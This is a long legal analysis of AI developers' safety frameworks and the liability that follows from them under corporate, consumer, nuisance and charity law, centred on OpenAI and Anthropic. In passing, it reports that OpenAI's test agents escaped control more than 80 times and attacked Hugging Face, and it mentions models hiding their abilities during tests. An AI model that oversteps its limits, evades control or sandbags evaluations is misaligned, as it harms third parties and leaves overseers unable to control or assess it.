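Directors may also be liable for violations they did not know about if they made no real effort to find out. This rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because the claim against them was weak. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

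Delaware's Supreme Court later held that a plaintiff can win such a case by showing either that the directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or that they had one but deliberately ignored the risks reported through it. Both require bad faith, so directors who honestly tried to make the system work have a defence even if it was imperfect.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the case about Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, made the first kind of claim more realistic. Managers had received test results showing dangerous bacteria in the company's plants, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers often briefed the board on operations. The court replied that this did not show that the directors themselves had made any effort to monitor the company's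 most important risk. The case settled for $60 million.

Two years later, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million. Such settlements are rare but large enough to worry directors and their insurers.

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring a safety framework it wrote itself. This could help a critic avoid the problem SolarWinds' stockholders faced. They lost because they could point to official guidance on cybersecurity but not to a broken law.

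But a critic would struggle to claim that OpenAI has no system for monitoring safety, because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) exists for that purpose. The critic would have a better chance of showing that directors received warnings and did nothing. Warnings that reached only engineers would not be enough, since the law does not automatically treat directors as knowing what staff know. If the chief executive hid the problem, the critic might do better to sue that executive, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers must also monitor the parts of the company they manage.

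A stockholder with a single share can bring these claims on a PBC's behalf, but must usually keep that share until the case ends. Massey's stockholders asked Strine to block the company's sale, but he refused, and once the sale took away their shares they could no longer sue on Massey's behalf.

Stockholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, but a 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. This makes it harder to get emails that prove what a director knew. An attorney general would normally bring a similar claim against the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

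### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over OpenAI's safety practices. He used laws that do not require him to prove what any director knew. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants.

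Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removed protections from those models, tested them in a flawed environment and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

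This uses a broken policy more directly than any claim about OpenAI's mission does. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the policy, the breach helps prove that the statement was misleading. Bonta does not need to show that the policy was law or part of a charitable purpose.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would therefore have to weigh harms against benefits, as in a dispute about the mission, but without deferring to the directors' view. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court used nuisance law to hold three companies responsible for promoting lead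 paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and return any money or property it obtained through unfair competition. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be only $400,000. But courts can also count misleading statements as separate violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

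A penalty against the Foundation would be awkward because it would come from charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect for the public. An order to improve testing would not have this problem.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other companies' failures could help OpenAI argue that its testing met the industry's normal standard, but they would not make a misleading statement about its own monitoring true. No court has ruled on either claim.

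### What the choice of claims shows

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Neither of his claims is for breach of a charitable trust or of the 2025 memorandum. This does not rule out an argument based on SB 53 or charity law, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other law.

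Bonta had good practical reasons to start with consumer law, so his choice doesn't mean he thinks OpenAI kept to its mission. A charity claim would require evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew and why they acted. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so he may not have that evidence yet.

The investigation was also wider than one incident. When Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, it said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Bonta could add claims to the lawsuit or bring a separate one. If OpenAI did refuse to give him information, it may also have broken its promise in the memorandum to provide timely information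 about its operations. A settlement could prevent further claims if he agreed to give up all claims arising from the incidents.

The lawsuit is also not evidence that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. By naming the Foundation, Bonta holds the nonprofit partly responsible for the alleged misconduct, but a charity can break consumer law while pursuing its proper purpose. It is also unclear why Bonta brought no separate SB 53 claim. The attack happened during internal testing, which the Frontier Governance Framework may barely cover, but Bonta has not given this as his reason.

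The consumer-law argument depends little on a company having a public purpose, as another lawsuit shows. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Google and Meta have no public benefit in their certificates, but the same law applies to them.

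Private groups have a harder task than Bonta because they must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff and resources to deal with a threat to its work. The groups could try to use that rule to enforce SB 53 indirectly. The companies would reply that the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, although SB 53 expressly reserves only the recovery of penalties for him.

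## Whether weakening a framework changes the charitable purpose

SB 53 allows a developer to openly weaken an inconvenient framework before a release instead of breaching it. A critic would then have to argue that the revision itself changed the purpose for which the law requires the charity to use its assets.

That argument depends on what kind of change the charity made. Suppose a charity exists to run a hospital:

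- It changes its purpose if it amends its certificate so that it can run a school instead.
- It changes its means if it replaces long hospital stays with day surgery.
- It abandons its purpose in practice if it leaves the certificate alone but rents the building to a hotel.

Directors can normally change the means of pursuing a charitable purpose whenever they think it sensible, but they have to take formal steps to change the purpose itself. If they abandon the purpose in practice, they breach their duties even though the certificate is unchanged. A safety framework is one of a developer's means, so directors may usually weaken it, and a critic has to show that they went much further and abandoned the purpose.

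### What a formal change of purpose requires

In Delaware, a nonprofit's board normally changes the nonprofit's purpose by voting to amend its certificate of incorporation and filing the amendment with the state. OpenAI's nonprofit may need more than a board vote. It told the IRS in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 that some of its governance decisions need approval from people other than the board.

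Some states also require public notice. New Hampshire requires certain corporations to notify the charities regulator of a proposed change of purpose and announce it in a newspaper at least 30 days before the vote. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the 21 days' notice it must give California's attorney general before OpenAI Group's mission changes.

An amendment clearly covers money the charity receives afterwards. Redirecting older assets is harder, because people gave them for the old purpose. The charity may need a court's permission under the doctrine of cy pres ("as near as possible"). A court can use cy pres if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then chooses a new purpose close to the old one. The Massachusetts law firm Bowditch (2024) gives the example of a fund for free hospital beds set up before Medicaid, the public health insurance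 programme for people on low incomes.

OpenAI would struggle to meet this test if it wanted to give up its mission, because a charity can still work towards AI that benefits humanity. But it doesn't need a court's approval to revise the Preparedness Framework, because nobody is known to have given it property on the condition that it follow the framework.

### Where courts have drawn the line

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons in Los Angeles had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy was a separate branch of medicine that emphasised muscles, bones and treatment by hand. In 1961, most of the college's trustees resolved to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. California's attorney general declined to help them because he thought the change would not harm the public interest.

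In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect" because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The majority trustees pointed out that the college's articles (California's name for a certificate of incorporation) covered all branches of "health maintenance". Traynor replied that, if the complaint was accurate, the college could teach ordinary medicine only as far as this helped train osteopaths.

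The court allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the teaching had changed that much, or what should happen to the college's assets of more than $1.5 million. The college became an ordinary medical school and later joined the University of California.

Under Traynor's reasoning, OpenAI could not defend a new purpose by arguing that it was as worthy as the old one. A critic likewise could not win merely by showing that the public would be safer under the old framework, because that is also an argument about the public interest, not the charity's purpose.

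In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California Court of Appeal case, the charity had a better argument than the college because its articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity". In 1971, it leased its hospital building to a hospital company for 25 years, at a minimum rent that would rise to $1 million a year, and planned to spend much of the money on free clinics. The court agreed that the charity could run clinics as well as a hospital. But it held that running a hospital was the primary purpose, relying on the charity's name, the wording of its articles, 44 years of practice and its statements to tax authorities. The charity therefore had to keep running the hospital or lose its assets to its designated successors.

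Massachusetts gave charities more freedom to amend their purposes. Hahnemann Hospital, a charity founded in 1892, practised homeopathy. It built its hospital around 1940 with money from a trust created by Mary Ida Converse. In 1984, the board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company and make grants instead. The next year, it widened the charity's purposes to include "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

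In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts attorney general argued that a charity may amend its purposes only to further its main existing purpose. The state's Supreme Judicial Court found no such limit in the statute. However, the hospital had promised in its bylaws never to depart from the terms of Converse's trust, which supported hospitals and convalescent homes. It therefore could not spend sale proceeds on its new, wider purpose if they came from the trust or from donations made before the 1985 amendment, though it could spend later unrestricted donations that way. The trust's terms also prevented the board from giving up the hospital unless it first decided that running it was "unwise or impracticable".

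The court did not decide what would have happened without the promise in the bylaws. But it warned that charities would have "unfettered discretion" if they could redirect old gifts just by amending their purposes. It repeated the attorney general's example of a home for abandoned animals that a later board turns into a laboratory for animal experiments.

OpenAI's nonprofit changed its stated purpose in April 2020. A critic could use *Hahnemann* to argue that assets the nonprofit acquired before then must still be used for the original purpose. That argument would do little to protect safety, because the original certificate did not mention it.

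### How the two frameworks changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. It also removed persuasion (a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour) from the tracked areas and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

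The same revision added written reports on how well safeguards work and a list of newer risks to research, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. It also added the clause on relaxing requirements to match a rival's. OpenAI said it revised the framework to concentrate on the most severe risks and make its rules clearer. Removing persuasion narrowed the framework, but the model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would have needed safeguards under both versions, so it is hard to see the removal as a change in OpenAI's purpose.

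The framework then stayed the same for at least 17 months. In August 2026, OpenAI promised an update because of Astra's cyber abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI credit for this but complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards, such as isolated testing environments, instead of applying standards it had written in advance. A framework can therefore become weaker without being revised, as models gain abilities it wasn't written to handle.

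Anthropic more clearly weakened its commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Since 2023, it had pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with the current conditional promise of delay. In exchange, Anthropic added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. It argued that the world could become less safe if it paused alone while less careful developers continued.

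Giving up the pledge to pause is a serious change, but it is a change of means rather than purpose, since Anthropic's certificate does not mention pausing. Because Anthropic is not a charity, neither cy pres nor the rule in *Queen of Angels* applies to its assets. A stockholder who accused the directors of neglecting the public benefit when they approved version 3.0 would have to overcome the safe harbor.

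### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax returns

Many people learned of a possible change in OpenAI's mission from its tax return for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement in the return no longer contained the word "safely". He took this as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

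Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but in her own list of the wordings it appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Willison found the same when he compared the filings. The returns before 2022 did mention "safe" AI.

| Tax year | What the mission statement in the return said about safety | Purpose in the certificate |
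|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | To fund AI research, development and distribution |
| 2020 | The same | From April, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity |
| 2021 | The goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The same as from April 2020 |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same goal, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same |
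| 2024 | Nothing | The same |

The purpose clause in the certificate never contained "safely", so the 2024 return made the tax wording match the legal purpose. A tax return only describes the charity to the IRS and cannot amend its certificate. A separate question on the form covers significant changes to the charity's governing documents. OpenAI answered yes, but it had just completed its restructuring, so the answer does not show that it changed its mission.

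Tax returns can still be evidence of a purpose. In *Queen of Angels*, the court held that the hospital's statements to tax authorities and its appeals for funds helped to "further bind" it to running a hospital. A critic could cite OpenAI's returns for 2022 and 2023 in the same way, even though OpenAI later deleted "safely" from the mission statement. The 2024 return is also useful to a critic because, outside the mission statement, it refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and lists the creation of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) among the nonprofit's achievements.

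This evidence is limited because the hospital's statements repeated what its articles already said, whereas "safely" would add a requirement that OpenAI's certificate lacks. A Delaware court would also normally consider the returns only if it first found the mission ambiguous.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation of its changing mission statements, which says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". This reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI changed its purpose. But if the goal is the same, OpenAI would find it hard to argue in court that the deletion made safety less important to its mission.

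### When revisions amount to abandonment

The courts in these cases looked at whether the charity would still do what it existed to do. No court is known to have decided how many revisions of a safety policy amount to abandoning a charity's purpose, and counting them would be a poor test because a charity could revise its framework every month and improve it each time.

Suppose that over four years OpenAI stops testing its models for dangerous cyber abilities, lets managers waive the safeguards against biological weapons, stops sending test results to the Safety and Security Committee, and finally abolishes the committee. OpenAI could defend the first two changes if it had other ways to measure and control the risks. Without the committee, though, the nonprofit might have nobody checking whether the company's models helped or harmed humanity. Its stated mission would be unchanged, but it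 would no longer be trying to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

That is the most defensible place to draw the line. Queen of Angels could add clinics to its hospital for decades, but it could not stop running the hospital. *Holt* gives some support to a complaint about gradual change, because Traynor treated a shift in the emphasis of the college's teaching as a question of fact for trial. But the osteopaths' case was easier to prove, since the trustees had passed resolutions to drop the college's distinctive name and join the other branch of medicine. OpenAI would presumably keep professing its mission, so a critic would have to prove abandonment from what the nonprofit did.

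The OpenAI Foundation could also abandon its purpose without changing the framework, by becoming only a grant-maker. The nonprofit reported one employee and $7.6 million in grants for 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and its grant areas include curing diseases and the effects of AI on jobs. If the Foundation gave up its control of the company and concentrated on these grants, it would be in a similar position to Hahnemann Hospital's board, which also planned to replace the charity's main activity with grants. OpenAI could reply that its mission is broad enough to pursue through grants alone. A critic would still have a better case than one based on deleting a test from the framework, because the nonprofit described itself to the IRS as OpenAI's governing body in its 2024 return.

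A charity that abandons its purpose can lose its property. The trial judge in a 1953 California Supreme Court case found that the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society had repudiated its charitable trust, and put a historical society in charge of its assets. A judge would be reluctant to do the same with the Foundation's enormous stake in OpenAI Group. An order to restore the SSC and its access to test results would be more realistic.

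### Why a weakened framework is harder to attack than a broken one

Imagine two developers, each controlled by a charity, that are about to release the same model without the safeguard against biological weapons. One leaves the requirement in its framework and ignores it. The other's board reads the test results, deletes the requirement on Monday, publishes the new framework and releases the model on Tuesday. The public faces the same danger from both releases, but a critic has much less to use against the second developer:

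- It has not broken its framework, so the critic cannot use a breach as evidence of carelessness or bad faith.
- It has not told the public that the safeguard is in place.
- Its board has made an informed decision, which the business judgment rule protects.

The critic would have to argue that the new policy is itself incompatible with benefiting humanity. That argument would again depend on the estimates of lives saved and lost, which a court would be reluctant to second-guess.

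The revision does not fully protect the developer. Directors who deleted the requirement without reading the test results, or only to meet a launch date, would be as exposed as directors who ignored it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could still halt the release.

The law therefore gives a developer a reason to lower its standards before a risky release instead of breaking them. Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change, the public might not learn that the developer had dropped a requirement until after it released the model. This weakens the argument that an open revision at least warns employees, journalists and the attorney general.

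## When an activity's harms defeat its public benefit

A critic who cannot prove a breach or a change of purpose could argue instead that a release does too much harm to count as charitable. English courts can deny charitable status to an organisation whose purpose would do more harm than good. American law denies it to organisations that pursue illegal ends or defy settled public policy. Courts and regulators developed these rules to judge an organisation's purpose or its overall activities, so the rules are hard to apply to a single release.

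### Weighing benefit against harm in English law

The National Anti-Vivisection Society campaigned for a British ban on experiments on living animals. A judge had accepted in 1895 that such societies were charities, and in the 1940s the society claimed exemption from tax on £2,876 of investment income. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim. Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity* gives the court's two reasons: the society's aims were political, and the harm a ban would do to medical research outweighed any benefit to the public.

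Under the court's test, a judge weighs all the good that would follow if the organisation achieved its purpose against all the harm. If the harm is greater, the purpose is not charitable. Good intentions are not enough. *Notes of Cases* (1948) reports that Lord Simonds strongly disapproved of the judge's reasoning in 1895, which had relied on the society's intention to benefit the community.

The evidence of harm was unusually strong. The tax commissioners who first heard the claim found it "proved conclusively" that animal experiments had produced a large amount of medical knowledge and many valuable cures. They had no direct evidence that the society's campaign improved public morals, and they concluded that the damage to public health would far outweigh any improvement.

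None of this harm had happened yet, because Parliament had not banned the experiments. The judges assessed it as if the society had already succeeded, and did not reduce it for the chance that Parliament would refuse the ban. Lord Wright wrote that a court must consider consequences it can only foresee or imagine, in a passage the Upper Tribunal later quoted in *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), a case about private schools.

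That method works for a purpose that is harmful in itself, but it does not suit the release of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer's purpose is to benefit humanity, and an outbreak would be a disastrous side effect. A court would therefore have to consider how likely an outbreak was.

Lord Porter, who dissented, could not see how a court would decide between witnesses who disagreed about whether a purpose was beneficial. This difficulty mattered little in the society's case because the evidence was so one-sided, but it would be serious if experts disagreed about whether the chance of an outbreak was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 400.

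### Private schools and the need for a clear case

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, included the test in its 2008 guidance on public benefit: "Benefits must be balanced against any detriment or harm." The Independent Schools Council, which represents private schools, challenged parts of the guidance in court, mainly over what fee-charging schools must do for people who cannot afford the fees. A group of education specialists joined the case and argued that private schools harm society by taking able pupils out of state schools and making it harder for poorer children to get ahead.

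The Upper Tribunal agreed that a court must weigh such harm if there is evidence for it, even when the purpose is as respectable as education. But it gave great weight to purposes that are ordinarily charitable and required critics to make "a clear case". It said the specialists' research-based opinions came "nowhere near" establishing the harm clearly. It added that some of the dispute was political and that judges could not properly resolve that part.

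Two of the tribunal's other points would help a critic of an AI developer. It rejected the argument that an individual school has no responsibility for harm that private schools cause collectively. A developer would likewise struggle to excuse its contribution to a danger by blaming the industry. The tribunal also said a court can consider the harm from pursuing a purpose in a particular way, even if other ways would clearly be charitable. A court could therefore accept that AI can benefit humanity and still object to releasing it without safeguards.

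However, the tribunal also held that an organisation's charitable status depends on what it was set up to do, not on what it later does. A charity normally remains a charity even if it operates harmfully, and a court can make its trustees run it properly. So even if a release were clearly harmful, it would be useful to ask whether the directors had failed in their duties, not whether the organisation was still a charity.

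### Trustees whose investments conflict with their purpose

In an English case about those duties, the trustees of two charities wanted to avoid investments that did not fit the Paris Agreement's goals for limiting global warming. The charities had about £64 million between them and worked mainly on protecting the environment and helping people in need. The policy would rule out more than half of publicly traded companies, so it might reduce the charities' income. An earlier judgment seemed to forbid any investment that directly conflicted with a charity's purpose, such as tobacco shares held by a cancer research charity. The trustees asked the High Court how strict that rule was.

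In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022), Mr Justice Michael Green held that there was no absolute ban on investments that conflict with a charity's purposes. Trustees have to weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious the financial loss from excluding the investment would be. If they do this properly and adopt a reasonable policy, they have done their duty, even if a judge would have chosen differently. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a commentary on the case, concluded that trustees have more discretion than lawyers had thought.

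The main dispute was about the financial loss. The Charity Commission and the attorney general argued that the trustees had not shown they had weighed it. Green disagreed because the trustees had set a target return of 4 percentage points above inflation, their investment manager thought it was achievable, and one trustee had openly acknowledged the risk of a short-term loss. Green did not expect precise figures, since conditions change quickly, but he thought the trustees should have recorded their reasons.

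His approach fits a model release better than the anti-vivisection test does, because it takes account of probability. It would also protect the informed board in the earlier example, which weighed the risk and recorded its reasons. Directors who never asked about the missing safeguard could not claim to have weighed the risk. The comparison is limited, though, because the trustees were deciding how to invest money, whereas a board that allows a dangerous release is deciding how to carry out the mission itself.

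### Illegal purposes and public policy in the United States

American law took from English trust law the rule that a charity's purpose may not be illegal or contrary to public policy. One judge gave the example of a school for pickpockets, which could not be a charity however well it taught its pupils.

The best-known American cases concern exemption from federal income tax. A charity that loses its exemption has less money for its work, but the purpose in its certificate does not change, and its directors still cannot spend its assets on something else.

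Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, banned dating between students of different races. The Internal Revenue Service revoked its tax exemption, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The court held that an organisation is not charitable if it violates a fundamental public policy, even if it breaks no particular law.

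*Illegality and Public Policy Considerations*, an IRS training text by Wright and Rotz, explains that the court relied on federal legislation and executive orders to establish that there was a firm national policy against racial discrimination in education. Members of Congress had also introduced 13 bills to overturn the IRS's position, all of which died in committee. Because the policy was so well established, the court did not need to measure the harm to individual students or decide how to treat speculative or future harm.

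There is no comparable agreement about AI safeguards. SB 53 is a state AI law, and President Trump opposes such laws. But the United States has a firm policy against biological weapons, and a developer that set out to help people make them would have no defence. A developer that releases a model to speed up drug research, while accepting a small risk of misuse, is in a very different position.

The Supreme Court also did not decide whether an organisation that otherwise benefits the public can lose its exemption because some of its activities violate the law or public policy. This is the most important question for a single release.

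### Planned and repeated illegality

The IRS has gone further than the court on illegal activities. In *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), it denied tax exemption to a peace organisation that mainly sponsored antiwar protests. The organisation urged demonstrators to break local laws by blocking traffic and disrupting the work of government. The IRS reasoned that planning these acts showed an illegal purpose, and that crime increases the burden on government, which charities are supposed to reduce.

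The ruling did not depend on evidence that anyone had been hurt. The IRS (1985) later explained that planning and sponsoring illegal acts is itself incompatible with charity. Future harm can therefore count against an organisation that intends the illegal act. But the ruling distinguished the organisation's deliberate encouragement of crime from "an isolated or inadvertent violation of a regulatory statute". A single release that violated California's SB 53 could still be isolated even if it was deliberate.

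If an organisation's purpose is legal, the IRS asks whether its illegal activities are substantial, considering both their amount and their seriousness, so one sufficiently serious act can be enough for it to lose its exemption. Wright and Rotz quote a 1971 internal IRS memorandum, according to which an organisation would have to commit a great many pollution violations to lose its exemption, but would lose it if only 0.01% of its activities were robbing banks.

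A 1991 memorandum about a hospital's financial deal with its doctors identified three facts that would make a violation substantial:

- The directors and most senior managers approved the deal, knowing that it might violate public policy.
- The violation was central to how the hospital carried out its charitable work.
- It could harm the people the hospital existed to serve.

A critic could argue that all three facts apply to the release, because the directors knew about the missing safeguard, releasing models is central to OpenAI's work, and an outbreak would harm humanity, which the mission is meant to benefit. The third fact requires only potential harm, so the critic would not have to wait for an outbreak.

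This is the critic's best argument under the American rules, but it works only if the release is illegal or clearly contrary to public policy, and breaking a voluntary framework is neither. Where a law may apply but the organisation denies breaking it, the IRS generally waits for a court or the responsible agency to find a violation.

### One dangerous release

The English cases do not bind any American court, so they apply to a Delaware company only by analogy. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's Supreme Court preferred corporate principles to trust principles even for a charity. Radan has questioned whether the anti-vivisection decision is still good law in Australia, whose charity law also comes from England. A Delaware judge might still find the English reasoning useful, because American courts have decided little about how to weigh a charity's harms.

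In the example, the release is harmful on balance if the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 400, but not if it is 1 in 1,000. Nobody can tell which figure is right, so the critic would probably have no clear case even if the true chance were 1 in 400.

A 1 in 10 chance of the harm would far outweigh the benefit. If the critic could prove that probability, an English court would have good reason to stop the release. The court would probably not end the organisation's charitable status, because its purpose would still be to benefit humanity. A Delaware court could reach a similar result under *Oberly*, which limits acts that clearly threaten a charity's goals, so the English test would add little there.

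A breach of the framework would not decide any of these cases. Omitting a safeguard that would have made almost no difference does little harm, and releasing an extremely dangerous model is harmful even if the framework allows it.

### When a pattern of breaches might be enough

Suppose OpenAI Group releases five models over three years without the safeguards its framework requires. The Foundation's directors know about each release and never use their power to stop one. After the first two releases, a court rules that the company has violated SB 53. Someone then uses the third model to cause an outbreak that kills thousands of people, and the directors allow two more releases.

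The harm has happened, so the critic no longer has to rely on a disputed probability of harm. A court has also found that the company broke the law, and the directors' later decisions are hard to explain as an isolated mistake. The IRS could reasonably argue that the illegal activity was substantial. An English court might ask whether the charity's original character had been "blotted out", a phrase the Upper Tribunal used to distinguish a fatal failure to benefit the public from a temporary one.

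The Foundation could reply that OpenAI Group, a separate company, made the releases. According to Wright and Rotz, the IRS holds an organisation responsible for what its officers and employees do if they act with its authority or if it later approves their acts. The IRS may also treat a failure to object as approval. The rule was not designed for subsidiaries, but the Foundation's denial of responsibility would be much less convincing after five releases that it knew about and could have stopped than after one.

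Five late risk reports, by contrast, would resemble the pollution violations in the 1971 memorandum. The IRS would need many more late reports, affecting a large share of the organisation's work, before it could justify revoking an exemption.

When the IRS revokes an exemption over illegal conduct, it tends to have other reasons too. In *Determination Letter 201924018* (2019), it revoked an organisation's exemption partly because the executive director had acted illegally, and partly because of the organisation's lobbying and false statements in its application. A charity with a record as bad as the Foundation's in this example might also have broken other tax rules.

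Revoking the Foundation's exemption would leave its models online, and the resulting tax bill would reduce the money available for its charitable work. An attorney general with the same evidence would do better to ask a court to stop further releases or remove the directors.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group have no charitable status to lose. Delaware's definition of a public benefit includes reducing harm, but no Delaware rule strips a public benefit corporation of its status for causing harm. A critic of either company could cite the English balancing test only as a model of how sensible directors weigh dangers, and the company could reply that the test requires a clear case.

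## Competition as a mission-based reason for a risky release

Directors accused of a harmful release can reply that a less careful rival was going to release a similar model anyway. They can argue that the company serves humanity better by weakening its safeguards and remaining a leading developer than by stopping. If a court accepts this argument, a company can breach its safety framework and still claim that it was pursuing its mission.

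### What the argument assumes

In the example of the model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, directors who justify an immediate release by pointing to a rival have to believe five things:

1. The rival will release an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, whatever the company does.
2. Once the rival's model is available, the company's model adds little danger.
3. Waiting three months for the missing safeguard would cost the company its place among the leading developers.
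4. The company would use that place to do more good than the release does harm, for example by paying for safety research.
5. No safer option, such as releasing the model only to hospitals, would protect that place.

If all five are true, stopping is a mistake, because researchers and customers move to the rival, the least careful developer ends up building the most advanced AI, and the public still faces almost the same danger from weapons. A charity that allowed this in order to protect its own record would serve its mission badly.

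### The adjustment clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes part of this argument. A clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a rival could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

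The clause is much narrower than the general argument. It covers only safeguards in the area where the rival has been careless, so a rival's unsafe hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must also share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. A release with no safeguards could never qualify, because it would be no more protective than the most careless rival's. A filter that blocked most dangerous requests might qualify, if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase.

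The clause does not let OpenAI weaken a safeguard because it is losing customers, staff or its technical lead, so directors who weaken one for those reasons are relying on something other than the framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It could arguably accept modest safeguards because a careless rival has already released a similar model, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. But a rival's release can't make OpenAI's model count as less capable under the biological threshold, because the framework measures that threshold against the tools available in 2021.

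### Why Anthropic tied delay to its lead

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and competition was one of its main reasons. It argued that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations is "currently not possible". A company that promised to wait for such security might wait indefinitely.

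The promise to delay that replaced the pledge lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, so the promise could expire before the safeguards are ready. The promise would not apply at all in a close race against a careless rival.

Even so, Anthropic's directors could not claim that the policy forced them to release a model. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it states in the current policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when no promise requires it.

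### OpenAI's case for more capital

OpenAI made a related argument about money to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2025. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that donations could never have paid for the computing power OpenAI needed. GPT-3, released in 2020, required more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Without more capital, OpenAI's lawyers wrote, it would "be overtaken by far better funded for-profit enterprises" that had no commitment to safe and beneficial AI. They noted that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta as much as $65 billion.

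According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Sam Altman testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

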